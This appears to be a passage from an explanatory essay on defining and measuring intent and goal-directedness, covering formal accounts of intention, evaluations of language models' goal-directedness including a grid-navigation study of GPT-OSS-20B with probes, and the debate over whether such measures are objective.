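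Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which alternatives we compare. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) singles out this use of a reference set of actions as an important feature of the definition. Suppose a second lever would also save the five but kill two other people. Pulling the first lever is intended to save the five if we compare it with doing nothing, but not if we compare it with pulling the second lever, because the five would live either way and the bystander's only reason to prefer the first lever is that it kills fewer people.

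Whether an effect is intended also depends on what the agent believes. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) defines intention relative to the agent's subjective causal model and counts means to an end as intended. A bystander who mistakes the loop for an ordinary siding therefore kills the man as a side effect, even though his body is what saves the five. Lawyers may also count a virtually certain side effect as intended, even if nobody wanted it. They call this oblique intent, and *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach to include it.

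We can use these definitions to work out what an agent intends once we have its beliefs and its utility function, but not to find either. A bystander who hated the man and cared nothing for the five would also pull the lever. We could test for the grudge by moving the man to safety, telling the bystander, and seeing whether they still pulled it. But we would have to be sure that the bystander believed us, so an experiment that separates two goals may still rest on an assumption about beliefs.

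### Tests on language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability or may not be trying. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) try to separate the two by asking how far a model uses its capabilities towards a given goal. If a model can look up prices and can add up prices it is given, but guesses when asked for the cheapest basket, it seems to fail for lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks that combine several capabilities, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. This result is limited to models of early 2025, and it depends on how the observer divides a task into capabilities, because combining two skills may itself be a skill that a model lacks.

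In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined one fairly small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, in more detail. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move about 97% of the time in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest.

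They then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which made the grids harder. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference. This counts against explanations based on simple habits, such as a tendency to go right.

Arghal and colleagues also varied whether the model needed a key. When it needed the key to open a door on the way to the goal, it collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in only 17% of runs. This is roughly what we would expect if the model collected the key as a means to the goal. But three quarters of its non-optimal moves in these runs were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short paths and a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared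 with 76% in the same grid without the key.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could describe this as a slight desire for keys, or as a false belief that keys help to reach the goal. The 17% fits both descriptions equally well. One possible test is to tell the model explicitly that the key does nothing, which should weaken a false belief but not a desire.

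To find out how the model represented the grid, Arghal and colleagues trained a smaller network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The probe was right about 70% of the time, and on average it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. About 82% of the model's moves were best moves on the probe's map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 58% on average were best moves on the probe's map. Some mistakes may have been sensible moves based on an inaccurate map. But some of these matches will be luck, since two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid. Overall, the model's moves fitted the true grid slightly better than the probe's map.

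A probe only reads the model's activity, so it can find a map there even if the map has no influence on the moves. Arghal and colleagues therefore also intervened, replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a run in which the model or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probe had found the map, didn't change the moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either where the model processed the grid or just before it produced a move. They describe these experiments as preliminary. The evidence that the model's activity contains a rough map is therefore good, but the evidence that this map guides its moves is so far only weak.

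### In the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that behavioural tests and attempts to find goals inside a model both rely on questionable assumptions. According to Arghal and colleagues, Rajcic and Søgaard think behavioural methods fail when goals are coarse or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, or when several agents interact. Looking inside the model doesn't avoid the difficulty, because one still has to decide what would count as a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard propose instead to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting systems.

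Observers do have to make choices. The triangle that changed its mind was an agent only if the observer allowed for changes of mind, and the mouse that always went right was goal-directed towards a position but not towards cheese. But this doesn't mean the observer decides the results. Once somebody has chosen the variables, the utility function and the conditions, a mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 whoever does the calculation. A measured distance also depends on which two points we choose, and we don't usually think this makes distance subjective.

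A harder problem is that every system's behaviour fits some goal. The best reply is that fitting known behaviour is much easier than predicting new behaviour. Suppose two observers have watched a mouse go right ten times, with the cheese on the right each time. One thinks the mouse wants cheese, and the other thinks it wants to do exactly what it does. If somebody moves the cheese to the left and lets the mouse see it, the first observer predicts that the mouse will go left, while the second has to wait for it to move before saying what it wanted. Both descriptions fit if the mouse goes left, but only the first would have been wrong if it had gone right.

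McGregor and colleagues' result doesn't count against this reply, because their observer starts with the system's whole policy. Dennett attributed goals because doing so helps with prediction, and an observer with nothing left to predict can't prefer one goal to another on those grounds. Real observers have seen only some of a system's responses. If attributing a goal to the system keeps giving them correct predictions as conditions change, that is evidence of a pattern in the system that they didn't put there.

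This reply doesn't guarantee a single answer. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent observes everything relevant, is optimal, and generalises perfectly to new environments, and that the observer can design those environments. Arghal and colleagues doubt that agents built from language models meet these conditions. A mouse that passes every test with the cheese may want cheese or whatever smells like it. Someone could test this by putting the smell on one side and the cheese on the other. Until someone does, an observer can use either description, but which side the mouse would choose doesn't depend on the observer.
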